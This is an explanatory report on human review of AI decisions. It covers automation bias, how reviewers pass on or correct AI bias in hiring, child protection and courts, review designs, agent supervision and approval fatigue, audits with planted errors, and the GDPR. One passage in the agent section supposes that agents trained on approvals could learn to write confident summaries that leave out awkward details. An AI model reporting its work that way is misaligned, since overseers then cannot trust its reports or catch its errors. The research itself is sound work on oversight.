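If a system is usually right, following it may be the best policy even though it sometimes leads to mistakes. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this. Their chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it got about 51 percent of the questions right, compared with 46 percent for people without it. If people followed the chatbot's advice in the same way whatever its accuracy, access would help as long as it was right on more than 36 percent of such questions.

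For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance by the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

A pathologist who first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. If the errors of the person and the AI are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

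*h*² ÷ (*h*² + *a*²),

where *h* and *a* are the typical sizes of the human's and the AI's errors. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI's errors are typically half as large, it is 0.8, and the pathologist should settle on 56. Should the true figure turn out to be 40, the advice will have spoiled a perfect estimate, although the pathologist used it in the best possible way. People in general give advice a weight of only about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. Their own experts gave the AI's estimates nearly as much influence as their first judgements, which would be reasonable if the two were about equally accurate.

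A single error of commission therefore doesn't prove automation bias. To show that people rely on a system too much, a researcher has to show that they would do better by relying on it less or by choosing more carefully when to rely on it. An essay published in JAMA in August 2026 makes a stronger case for deference. According to Medical Economics, it argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so oversight by doctors might make care worse.

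Accepting an AI's output can be sensible on average but still bad for a particular group. Suppose 90 percent of cases come from a majority group and 10 percent from a minority. The AI is wrong in 4 percent of the majority's cases and 14 percent of the minority's, while a human reviewer working alone is wrong in 10 percent of both. A reviewer who accepts every output halves the overall error rate, from 10 to 5 percent, but raises the minority's from 10 to 14 percent. It would be better to follow the AI for the majority and use human judgement for the minority, but a reviewer who knows only the overall error rates has no reason to do so.

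## Do human reviewers correct an AI's bias, pass it on or add their own?

Reviewers who accept every recommendation leave an AI's bias unchanged. Those who override some may narrow or widen the gap in results between groups. Researchers have found examples of each outcome, sometimes with very similar tools.

### What overrides do to a gap

Suppose an AI recommends 60 of the 100 applicants in group A for an interview and 40 of the 100 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Reviewers then reverse 10 percent of the AI's decisions at random. Group A loses 6 of its 60 recommended applicants and gains 4 of the 40 the AI rejected, which leaves 58. Group B loses 4 and gains 6, which makes 42. The gap falls to 16 points.

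Now suppose the reviewers accept everyone the AI recommended, plus 20 percent of the people it rejected in group A and 5 percent of those it rejected in group B. Group A's acceptance rate rises by 8 points to 68 percent and group B's by 3 points to 43 percent, so the gap grows from 20 points to 25. If the groups are the same size, these reviewers widen the gap by overriding only 5.5 percent of the AI's recommendations, about half as many as the random reviewers overrode.

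In general, a group's final rate is

*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*u*,

where *r* is the share the AI recommends, *d* the share of those whom reviewers drop, and *u* the share of rejected people whom reviewers rescue. If *d* and *u* are the same for both groups, the final gap is the AI's gap multiplied by (1 − *d* − *u*), which can't make it larger. The gap can grow only if reviewers treat the groups differently. An employer who reports that staff change 10 percent of an AI's recommendations has therefore not shown whether review reduces bias. For that, one needs *d* and *u* for each group.

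Reviewers correct an AI only when they change recommendations that are wrong, so a smaller gap isn't proof of correction either. If all the AI's recommendations had been right, the random reviewers would have narrowed the gap by making mistakes in a tenth of cases.

### People who copied a biased hiring tool

The largest experiment on racially biased advice found that people mostly passed the bias on. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 Americans to choose candidates for 16 occupations, and analysed 1,526 of their choices (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). Each time, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Asian, both Black or both Hispanic. All five were men, and their names and club memberships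 signalled their race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

Participants first chose without advice. They then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in a random order. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its bias. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate level, they ran résumés through three real language models and copied the rate at which the models favoured white candidates. Other participants saw advice with the opposite bias. The table gives the estimates for the eight well-paid occupations.

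| Advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

The 90 percent figure is the share of cases in which participants picked two white candidates and one other. They therefore selected about 95 percent of the white candidates and 55 percent of the others, compared with about 75 percent of each when they had no advice.

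Participants followed the advice whichever group it favoured, so they don't seem to have been looking for support for their own preferences. Their opinion of the advice didn't reliably show how much it affected them. People who called it poor were still 45 points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when severely biased advice favoured the other group. Among those who said the advice had been unimportant to their decisions, severe bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favouring white candidates for well-paid jobs, changed choices by only 4 points on average, while severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Kyra Wilson told the University of Washington.

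The advice was easy to follow because the four main candidates were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the AI to break the tie. The experiment can't show how often a recruiter would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. The participants were also online volunteers rather than recruiters, and ChatGPT wrote the work histories. The researchers discarded about a third of the choices, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and others because of a mistake in the advice shown. Still, ties are common when many people apply for the same job, and an AI that breaks them all in the same direction could exclude a lot of people.

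### Bias that stays after the AI has gone

Reviewers may also learn an AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with statistical bias unrelated to groups of people. Participants diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether pictures of invented tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. Some also saw an AI's answer, which was always wrong for samples with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light, and correct for all other types.

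In one experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35 percent of these samples, compared with 6 percent for people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, those who had used it still got 18 percent wrong, compared with 5 percent for the others. In another experiment, the error rate fell only from 37 percent with the AI to 33 percent without it. People who started alone misclassified 7 percent, then 37 percent once the AI's advice appeared. About 81 percent of the participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

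These tests took place right after people used the AI, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that a warning reduced the inherited bias, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than those who never had it. The paper also cites a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

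Professional experience may not be enough to prevent this, because acting on a wrong label can produce evidence that seems to support it. Vinas and colleagues gave doctors 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. If a doctor treats 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 18 of the other 30, on average 18 patients will recover in the first group and 15 in the second, so the label looks right. The doctor would have to compare only the treated patients in each group to see that the drug works equally well in both. If the labels followed ethnicity or sex, one group would get less treatment, and its poorer recovery would seem to justify treating it less.

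An AI can also exaggerate a bias it learned from people and then pass the larger bias on to other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53 percent of the time. A model trained on their answers chose it 65 percent of the time.

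This happens because a model can reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer when it can't tell cases apart. If every set has a 53 percent chance of being labelled "sad" and the picture contains no further clue, the best guess is always "sad". When the researchers trained the model on random labels of which 53 percent were "sad", it labelled every set "sad". When they used accurate labels with the same share of "sad", the model's bias stayed at 3 points.

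New participants then judged more faces and saw the model's answer after each of their own. They had chosen "sad" 50 percent of the time beforehand, but by the last round they chose it 61 percent of the time, even though they still answered before seeing the model's answer. People who instead saw other humans' answers showed no such change. When the researchers said the model's answers came from a person, the figure in the last round was 55 percent, so both the answers and the AI label contributed to the change.

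Glickman and Sharot found a similar but smaller effect on judgements about people. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85 percent of the results showed white men. After viewing some of these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28 to 27 percent. The researchers did not train another model on the more biased answers, so they have shown that bias can pass from people to an AI and back, but not that it keeps growing. Participants also made more accurate judgements after working with an accurate AI, so the same kind of learning can be useful.

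### Reviewers who trust some advice more than other advice

In the hiring experiment, people followed advice in either direction. In *selective adherence*, people instead follow an AI's advice more readily when it fits what they already believe about a group. This can create a bias that the AI doesn't have. Suppose an AI wrongly flags 10 percent of the people in each of two groups, and reviewers accept 90 percent of the wrong flags in one group and 60 percent in the other. The final error rates are 9 and 6 percent.

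In a study in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This bias was about as strong when the prediction came from a human expert as when it came from an algorithm.

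When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they found no selective adherence. The Netherlands had recently had a scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. The researchers suggest that this had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants differ from the earlier participants in other ways, and nobody ran the same test on them before the scandal.

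Politics can have a similar effect. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 people made 115,960 decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. Reviewers did not reliably correct the algorithm's errors, and the kind of errors they made depended on their political preferences. Clearer instructions and rewards for accuracy both helped, but the reviewers still made more errors than the algorithm did alone. If staff with different politics make errors in opposite directions, an organisation's decisions could look fair on average even though each applicant's chances depended on who reviewed their case.

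A risk score can make people's predictions more accurate overall and still introduce a racial disparity in how they use it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants predicted whether defendants would commit crimes. Participants who saw an algorithm's score were more accurate than those who didn't, though less accurate than the algorithm. The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect differed by race.

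### Judges who override risk scores

Judges seem to follow algorithms less readily than the participants in the hiring experiment did. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studies consistently find that judges often override risk scores, and in Virginia the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Over-reliance is therefore a smaller worry in these courts, but frequent overrides leave more room for a judge's own bias.

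*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), an article about college admissions, cites research in which judges' discretion widened racial disparities in pretrial detention. Alex Albright's study of Kentucky judges shows how this can happen. A 2011 state law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but let judges override it. Albright found that, among defendants with moderate scores, judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The default was the same for both groups, so the difference came from the judges' overrides.

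In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from the sentencing tool's advice were related to defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. When judges departed from the advice for Black defendants, they tended to give longer sentences. This may be prejudice, but the judges could also have been responding to facts about the cases that were missing from the researchers' records.

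It is hard to tell whether overrides improve decisions, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this by comparing judges who release more people with those who release fewer, since courts assign cases to them at random. They studied 62 judges and found that about 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The remaining judges did better than the algorithm.

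The researchers then looked for what the successful judges did differently. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked. The successful ones were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. With so few judges, this is only suggestive, but it shows why extra information doesn't always help, since a judge has to know which of it matters.

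The first randomised trial of a risk score in court found no clear effect. It tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases, and the court followed the recommendations in 70 percent of the cases where it saw them. Neither false positives nor false negatives changed significantly, overall or by race or sex. But the trial had only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note in a study of child protection discussed below, so it can't show what other judges would do. Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that judges vary a great deal.

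### Child-protection workers who narrowed a gap

The best-known case of people correcting an AI involves the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses when deciding which families to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared child welfare workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child the tool labelled high-risk.

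| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates was 10.8 percentage points smaller under the workers' decisions than it would have been under the tool's rule. The workers investigated fewer children, which explains part of the difference, but the relative gap was also smaller. Black children were 36 percent more likely than white children to face an investigation under the tool's rule, and 16 percent more likely under the workers' decisions.

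The workers' rates hardly changed when the tool arrived (first row of the table), so they may have kept its disparity out of their decisions mainly by deciding much as they had before. They also kept most of the disparity that already existed. However, they may have chosen different children even though the totals were similar, and other things may have changed over the same period.

It is also unclear whether the workers' decisions were more accurate than the tool's alone would have been. An earlier version of the analysis found that the tool would have been 4.5 points more accurate. After the county supplied corrected data, the tool was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any firm conclusion about which was better. Accuracy is a doubtful measure here because the tool may help cause the removals it predicts. The comparison also used scores that the county recalculated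 after finding a glitch, so they were not always the scores the workers saw.

A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that people and an algorithm can improve each other's decisions. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases in another American county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. In a random selection of cases, they could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They did not have to use it, but they looked at it in at least 73 percent of decisions.

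Children whose cases included the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers did not investigate more families overall. Differences in harm between groups of children, including ethnic and family income groups, roughly halved, but these estimates were not statistically significant by the usual standard.

When workers did not have the score, they investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for known risks. When they had it, they investigated Black children with low scores about as often as other low-scoring children. The tool seems to have reduced the workers' bias, but only 4 percent of the children were Black, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

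The workers also seem to have corrected the tool. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have led to more disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers could not, legally or practically, let the algorithm make the decisions for one group, so they had to estimate what it would have done.

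### When do reviewers correct an AI?

Reviewers are more likely to correct an AI if they have information it lacks. The child-protection score used a family's past records, while the workers also had the caller's account of what was happening now. They knew what the score was based on, and their notes suggest that it let them discuss changes in the family's circumstances instead of searching through its history. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases. But participants in the hiring experiment had four good candidates and no further information that could show the AI was wrong.

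Discussing a case may also help. The score reduced disparities more in larger teams, perhaps because someone who relies on a stereotype has to defend it to colleagues. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways.

Reviewers also need to recognise a particular bias before they can correct it. The Dutch civil servants had just seen a discrimination scandal, and some participants in the hiring experiment resisted advice that matched a familiar stereotype. Neither result suggests that people would notice an unfamiliar bias, such as a model that marks down applicants from one town. A reviewer may never notice such a pattern from a few cases a day, even if it would be obvious to someone comparing a thousand.

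Some judges improved on the algorithm but most did not, so professional status alone doesn't determine whether a reviewer will improve on an AI. The laboratory and field results can't be compared directly, because the hiring researchers designed the advice and knew which of it was biased, whereas in a real court or child-protection office the right decision is often uncertain even years later. An organisation can at least record the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the person's group, and calculate how often reviewers overturn favourable and unfavourable recommendations for each group. If it also follows up the cases reviewers changed, it can begin to find out whether they are changing the right ones.

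## Which ways of organising human review catch more errors?

If reviewers miss an AI's errors, their organisation can change when they see the AI's answer, what information they see with it, how they are trained and which cases they review. Researchers have tested all four changes, mostly in short experiments. No arrangement has worked in every setting, and few of the experiments measured errors separately for different groups of people.

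### Deciding before seeing the AI

*Cognitive forcing* is a review design that makes people think before they rely on an AI, for example by having them record their own answer first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgements. An early test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the AI's advice did. But the designs that worked best tended to annoy people, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

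A more recent trial found no benefit from having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in earlier tests, but in the trial it was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, recorded their own answer, and could change it after seeing the AI's.

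As the AI got worse, participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent. On the last ten recordings, those who decided first got 52 percent right and those who saw the AI first got 65 percent. The published averages and spreads give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points for this 13-point gap. Deciding first may therefore have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

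Participants who decided first gave equally good answers on their own throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. They seem to have treated each disagreement with the AI as evidence that they were wrong. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI was getting worse, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly.

The order of advice did matter in a larger study of skin disease. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors. When the AI was wrong, people in both groups who saw its suggestion first did worse than those who made their own diagnosis first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that doctors deferred especially strongly when the suggestion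 came with a written explanation.

The results may conflict because the AIs were wrong at different rates. Xu and colleagues' AI was right about four times in five, so disagreements were unusual and people could treat them as a reason to look again. In the heart-sound trial, participants repeatedly disagreed with a system they believed was almost perfect. That trial was also much smaller, with 24 people in each group.

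Recording a reviewer's answer before they see the AI's advice is useful even if it doesn't improve decisions, because it shows whether the advice corrected a wrong judgement or changed a right one to a wrong one. An organisation can count both outcomes for each group. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may also help reviewers keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time.

### Explaining the AI's answer

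Xu and colleagues asked members of the public to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, and gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's prediction.

| What came with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
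| Highlighted areas of the picture | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar pictures with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped people most when the AI was right also misled them most when it was wrong. This suggests that the explanations made the AI more persuasive without helping people judge when to believe it. The written explanations still did better overall because the AI was right on ten of every twelve pictures.

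If people reacted the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, a written explanation would work better than a prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time. This matters for bias because, if a tool is right 85 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent for another, adding written explanations would help the first group and hurt the second.

The doctors had the harder task of naming the disease from a picture. Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient to the AI's mistakes, but unaided they named the right disease first only 11.5 percent of the time, so wrong advice could not reduce their accuracy much further. Experience probably also helped, since medical students who did the same task deferred more to wrong advice.

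Explanations can improve experts' decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* describes a test in which 76 dermatologists scored 79.9 percent with an AI that gave no explanations and 82.7 percent with one that explained its predictions. With the explanations, 34 of them did better, but 20 did worse.

An explanation can also describe the AI's bias instead of its reasoning. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-expert Americans to grant or deny parole, using profiles adapted from court records. Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's racial bias. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates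 was 27 percentage points when deciding alone, 17 with the recommendation, and 11 with the chart added. Overall accuracy stayed near 60 percent, and the chart made little difference to how often people agreed with the AI.

The gap probably shrank because the numbers of cases were unequal. The researchers ignored the direction of each participant's gap, so chance alone creates a gap, which is larger when there are fewer cases. An unbiased person who is right 60 percent of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report that they simulated this problem beforehand and found no significant effect. But chance would produce gaps so close to the observed ones that the experiment gives little reason to think the chart made anyone fairer. The chart also made the system harder to use, and when asked which group the AI was biased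 against, participants answered correctly only 60 percent of the time.

### Warnings about particular cases

A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't show a reviewer which answers to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about individual cases in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They asked 72 doctors with training in AI to diagnose six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

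Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Flawed recommendations had lowered scores by about 14 points in Qazi's earlier trial, so the cues might undo roughly half of the damage, though the two trials used different doctors. It is also unclear from the new trial how much of the improvement came from the traffic light, because the same doctors saw both cues.

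The method works only if the checking models detect the error. In this trial, researchers planted the errors, which may be easier to spot than errors that several models would make themselves. Suppose all the models learned from records in which doctors often missed heart disease in women. They would tend to give the same wrong answer, the light would be green, and a reviewer might check less carefully than with no light.

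### Training reviewers about bias

Wilson and colleagues tested bias training in their hiring experiment by having some participants take an implicit association test before they chose candidates and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, "white" and "high status" share a key, compared with when "Black" and "high status" do. Workplace courses on unconscious bias use similar tests.

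Among people who took the test first, the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in well-paid jobs was about 13 percent higher. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change appeared in low-paid jobs, where people chose Asian candidates about 13 percent less often. Both shifts go against common stereotypes. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so these are trends, but the effect of taking the test first did differ significantly between well-paid and low-paid jobs.

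The result also doesn't show that the test helped people resist the AI, because the estimates combine choices made with no advice, neutral advice and biased advice. People may have chosen differently in all three cases. The strength of a person's measured associations didn't help predict their choices either. A five-minute exercise is short enough to try, but a shift of this size would not offset severely biased advice, which participants followed about 90 percent of the time. The experiment can't show whether the shift lasts until the next day.

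### Dividing the cases between people and the AI

Another approach is to have people review only some cases. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out a rule for this and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned more for accurate answers. An AI gave each statement a probability *x* of being true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70 percent of statements with an *x* of 0.7 were true.

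Anyone who simply follows the AI calls a statement true when *x* is above 0.5, and is right with probability

max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

Let *V*(*x*) be how often people are right after seeing *x*. Under the rule, the AI decides whenever max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is greater than *V*(*x*), and otherwise a person sees *x* and decides. The table applies the rule to three values.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see the probability | Who should decide |
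|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | The AI |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | A person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | The AI |

The full results put the boundaries at 0.33 and 0.69, with people deciding the cases in between.

People who used the information well would never do worse than the AI, because they have its probability as well as their own knowledge. These participants did worse on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. For example, 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it gave even odds, though Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this reduced accuracy only modestly.

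This under-use of advice seems to contradict the experiments in which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers. One likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot gives an answer with a fluent justification, whereas these participants saw only a number that made the uncertainty explicit. They also learned the right answer after each statement.

In a second experiment, people working alone were right 68.9 percent of the time, and people who saw the AI's probability for every statement were right 72.3 percent of the time. The AI alone would have scored 73.3 percent. Dividing the cases by the rule raised accuracy to 74.9 percent, or 74.7 percent when the people deciding the uncertain cases couldn't see the AI's probability. Most of the gain came from choosing the right cases for people, not from showing them the AI's probability.

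The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. People's share of the cases would fall from 45.5 to 13.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol would score 86.4 percent alone and 86.7 percent under the rule, but only 83.0 percent if people made every decision with its help.

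The rule is designed to maximise overall accuracy, which can hide a bias. Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure of its answer in each of 1,000 cases. It is right in 828 of the 900 cases from a majority group (92 percent) and in 72 of the 100 from a minority group, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy of 90 percent. If people would get 80 percent right in both groups, the rule assigns all of these cases to the AI, even though people would be more accurate for the minority group. Nobody would then see the AI's 28 errors in that group. An organisation can detect this problem by comparing the AI's stated confidence with its actual accuracy in each group before automating anything, and it can keep sending a random sample of the confident cases to people afterwards.

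### Supervising an AI agent

The reviewers discussed so far each had one answer to check. An AI agent instead carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and sending messages, and may ask its user to approve some of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this supervision weakens the abilities it depends on. Plans and actions arrive faster than users can read them, and after many requests users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*. In research the paper cites, even experienced software developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

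Checking steps one by one can also miss a bias that is visible only in the result. Suppose an agent sorts job applications, and one of its 40 steps discards everyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment, which removes more women than men. The filter seems plausible to a manager who approves each step, but one who compares the shortlist with the full list of applicants can see that most of the women have been removed.

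Over time, people who leave the work to an agent may lose the knowledge they need to supervise it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues make the strong claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", but their evidence on agents is still thin. It includes programmers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, studies of other kinds of automation, and a study that recorded weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The danger is plausible, but its size is unknown because none of this evidence measures how many of an agent's errors a supervisor catches after a year on the job.

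They also reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Users might still learn which requests deserve attention, but only if they find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

Tired users approve whatever is quick to read. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train agents on them, the agents could learn to write confident summaries that leave out awkward details.

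Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies. Developers can define what an agent may do without permission, so that it asks less often. They can also let it finish a unit of work before showing all the changes together, and use software to check whatever doesn't need judgement. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from approving it. Several of these remedies come from research on older systems, and Mitchell and colleagues call for studies of how well they work with agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines the narrower question of how people locate and define an error in an agent's work.

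### How to test a review arrangement

An organisation can measure how well its own reviewers do without waiting for those studies. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes that any executive who relies on human oversight test it by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers first need a fair chance to catch them. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 article that names four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

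To detect bias as well as carelessness, the test could run as follows.

1. Collect cases for which independent experts have agreed on the right answer, with enough from each group.
2. Plant errors in both directions. For loans, this means refusing some good applicants and approving some bad ones, in the same proportions for each group.
3. Leave most of the AI's output correct, because reviewers who keep meeting errors will become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work. Make sure that no planted error affects a real applicant.
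4. Assign cases at random to people working alone and to people working with the AI. Score the AI's normal output on the same cases too.
5. For each group and each direction, calculate the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, and the share of correct answers they spoiled.

The direction of the errors matters because an overall figure can hide a bias in the review itself. Suppose the test produces these results.

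| Applicants | Wrongful refusals caught | Wrongful approvals caught |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 50% |
| Group B | 50% | 80% |

Review can favour one group even when reviewers catch the same share of errors in both. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 100 good applicants and wrongly approves 100 bad ones in each group. Reviewers catch 65 percent of each group's errors, but 20 good applicants from group A and 50 from group B are still refused, while 50 bad applicants from A and 20 from B keep their loans.

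Small tests can't measure such differences reliably. With 20 planted errors in each cell of the table, a catch rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. With 100 in each cell, the margin falls to about 10 points, but the four cells then need 400 planted errors in total. If errors are to make up only 5 percent of the cases, reviewers have to check 8,000 cases. A small organisation might have to pool the results of all its reviewers over several months.

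Planted errors also test only for mistakes that somebody thought of. Experts can find others by re-examining a random sample of ordinary decisions without seeing the AI's or the reviewer's answers. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planted errors, but warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who fear this may start rejecting correct answers to be safe, so step 5 counts those rejections as well.

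Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards for people working with an AI: they should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants missed the first standard when the AI worked well, scoring 81 percent while the AI alone scored 90. When the AI worked badly, they did worse than people alone, missing the second. An organisation should make both comparisons for each group, because people with the AI can do best overall and still do worse than people alone for one group. If the AI alone does best for every group, reviewers' time would be better spent on cases where the AI's confidence is low.

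## What does the law require of human review?

Laws on human review usually require a person to take part in a decision, and some also require that person to have training and authority. None of the main European, British or Californian rules sets a minimum share of an AI's errors that reviewers must catch.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted automated decisions since 2018. Article 22, in the version the EU's highest court interpreted in 2023, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them, as a refusal of credit does. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

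The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company can pay someone to click "accept". The CJEU narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but said that the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions.

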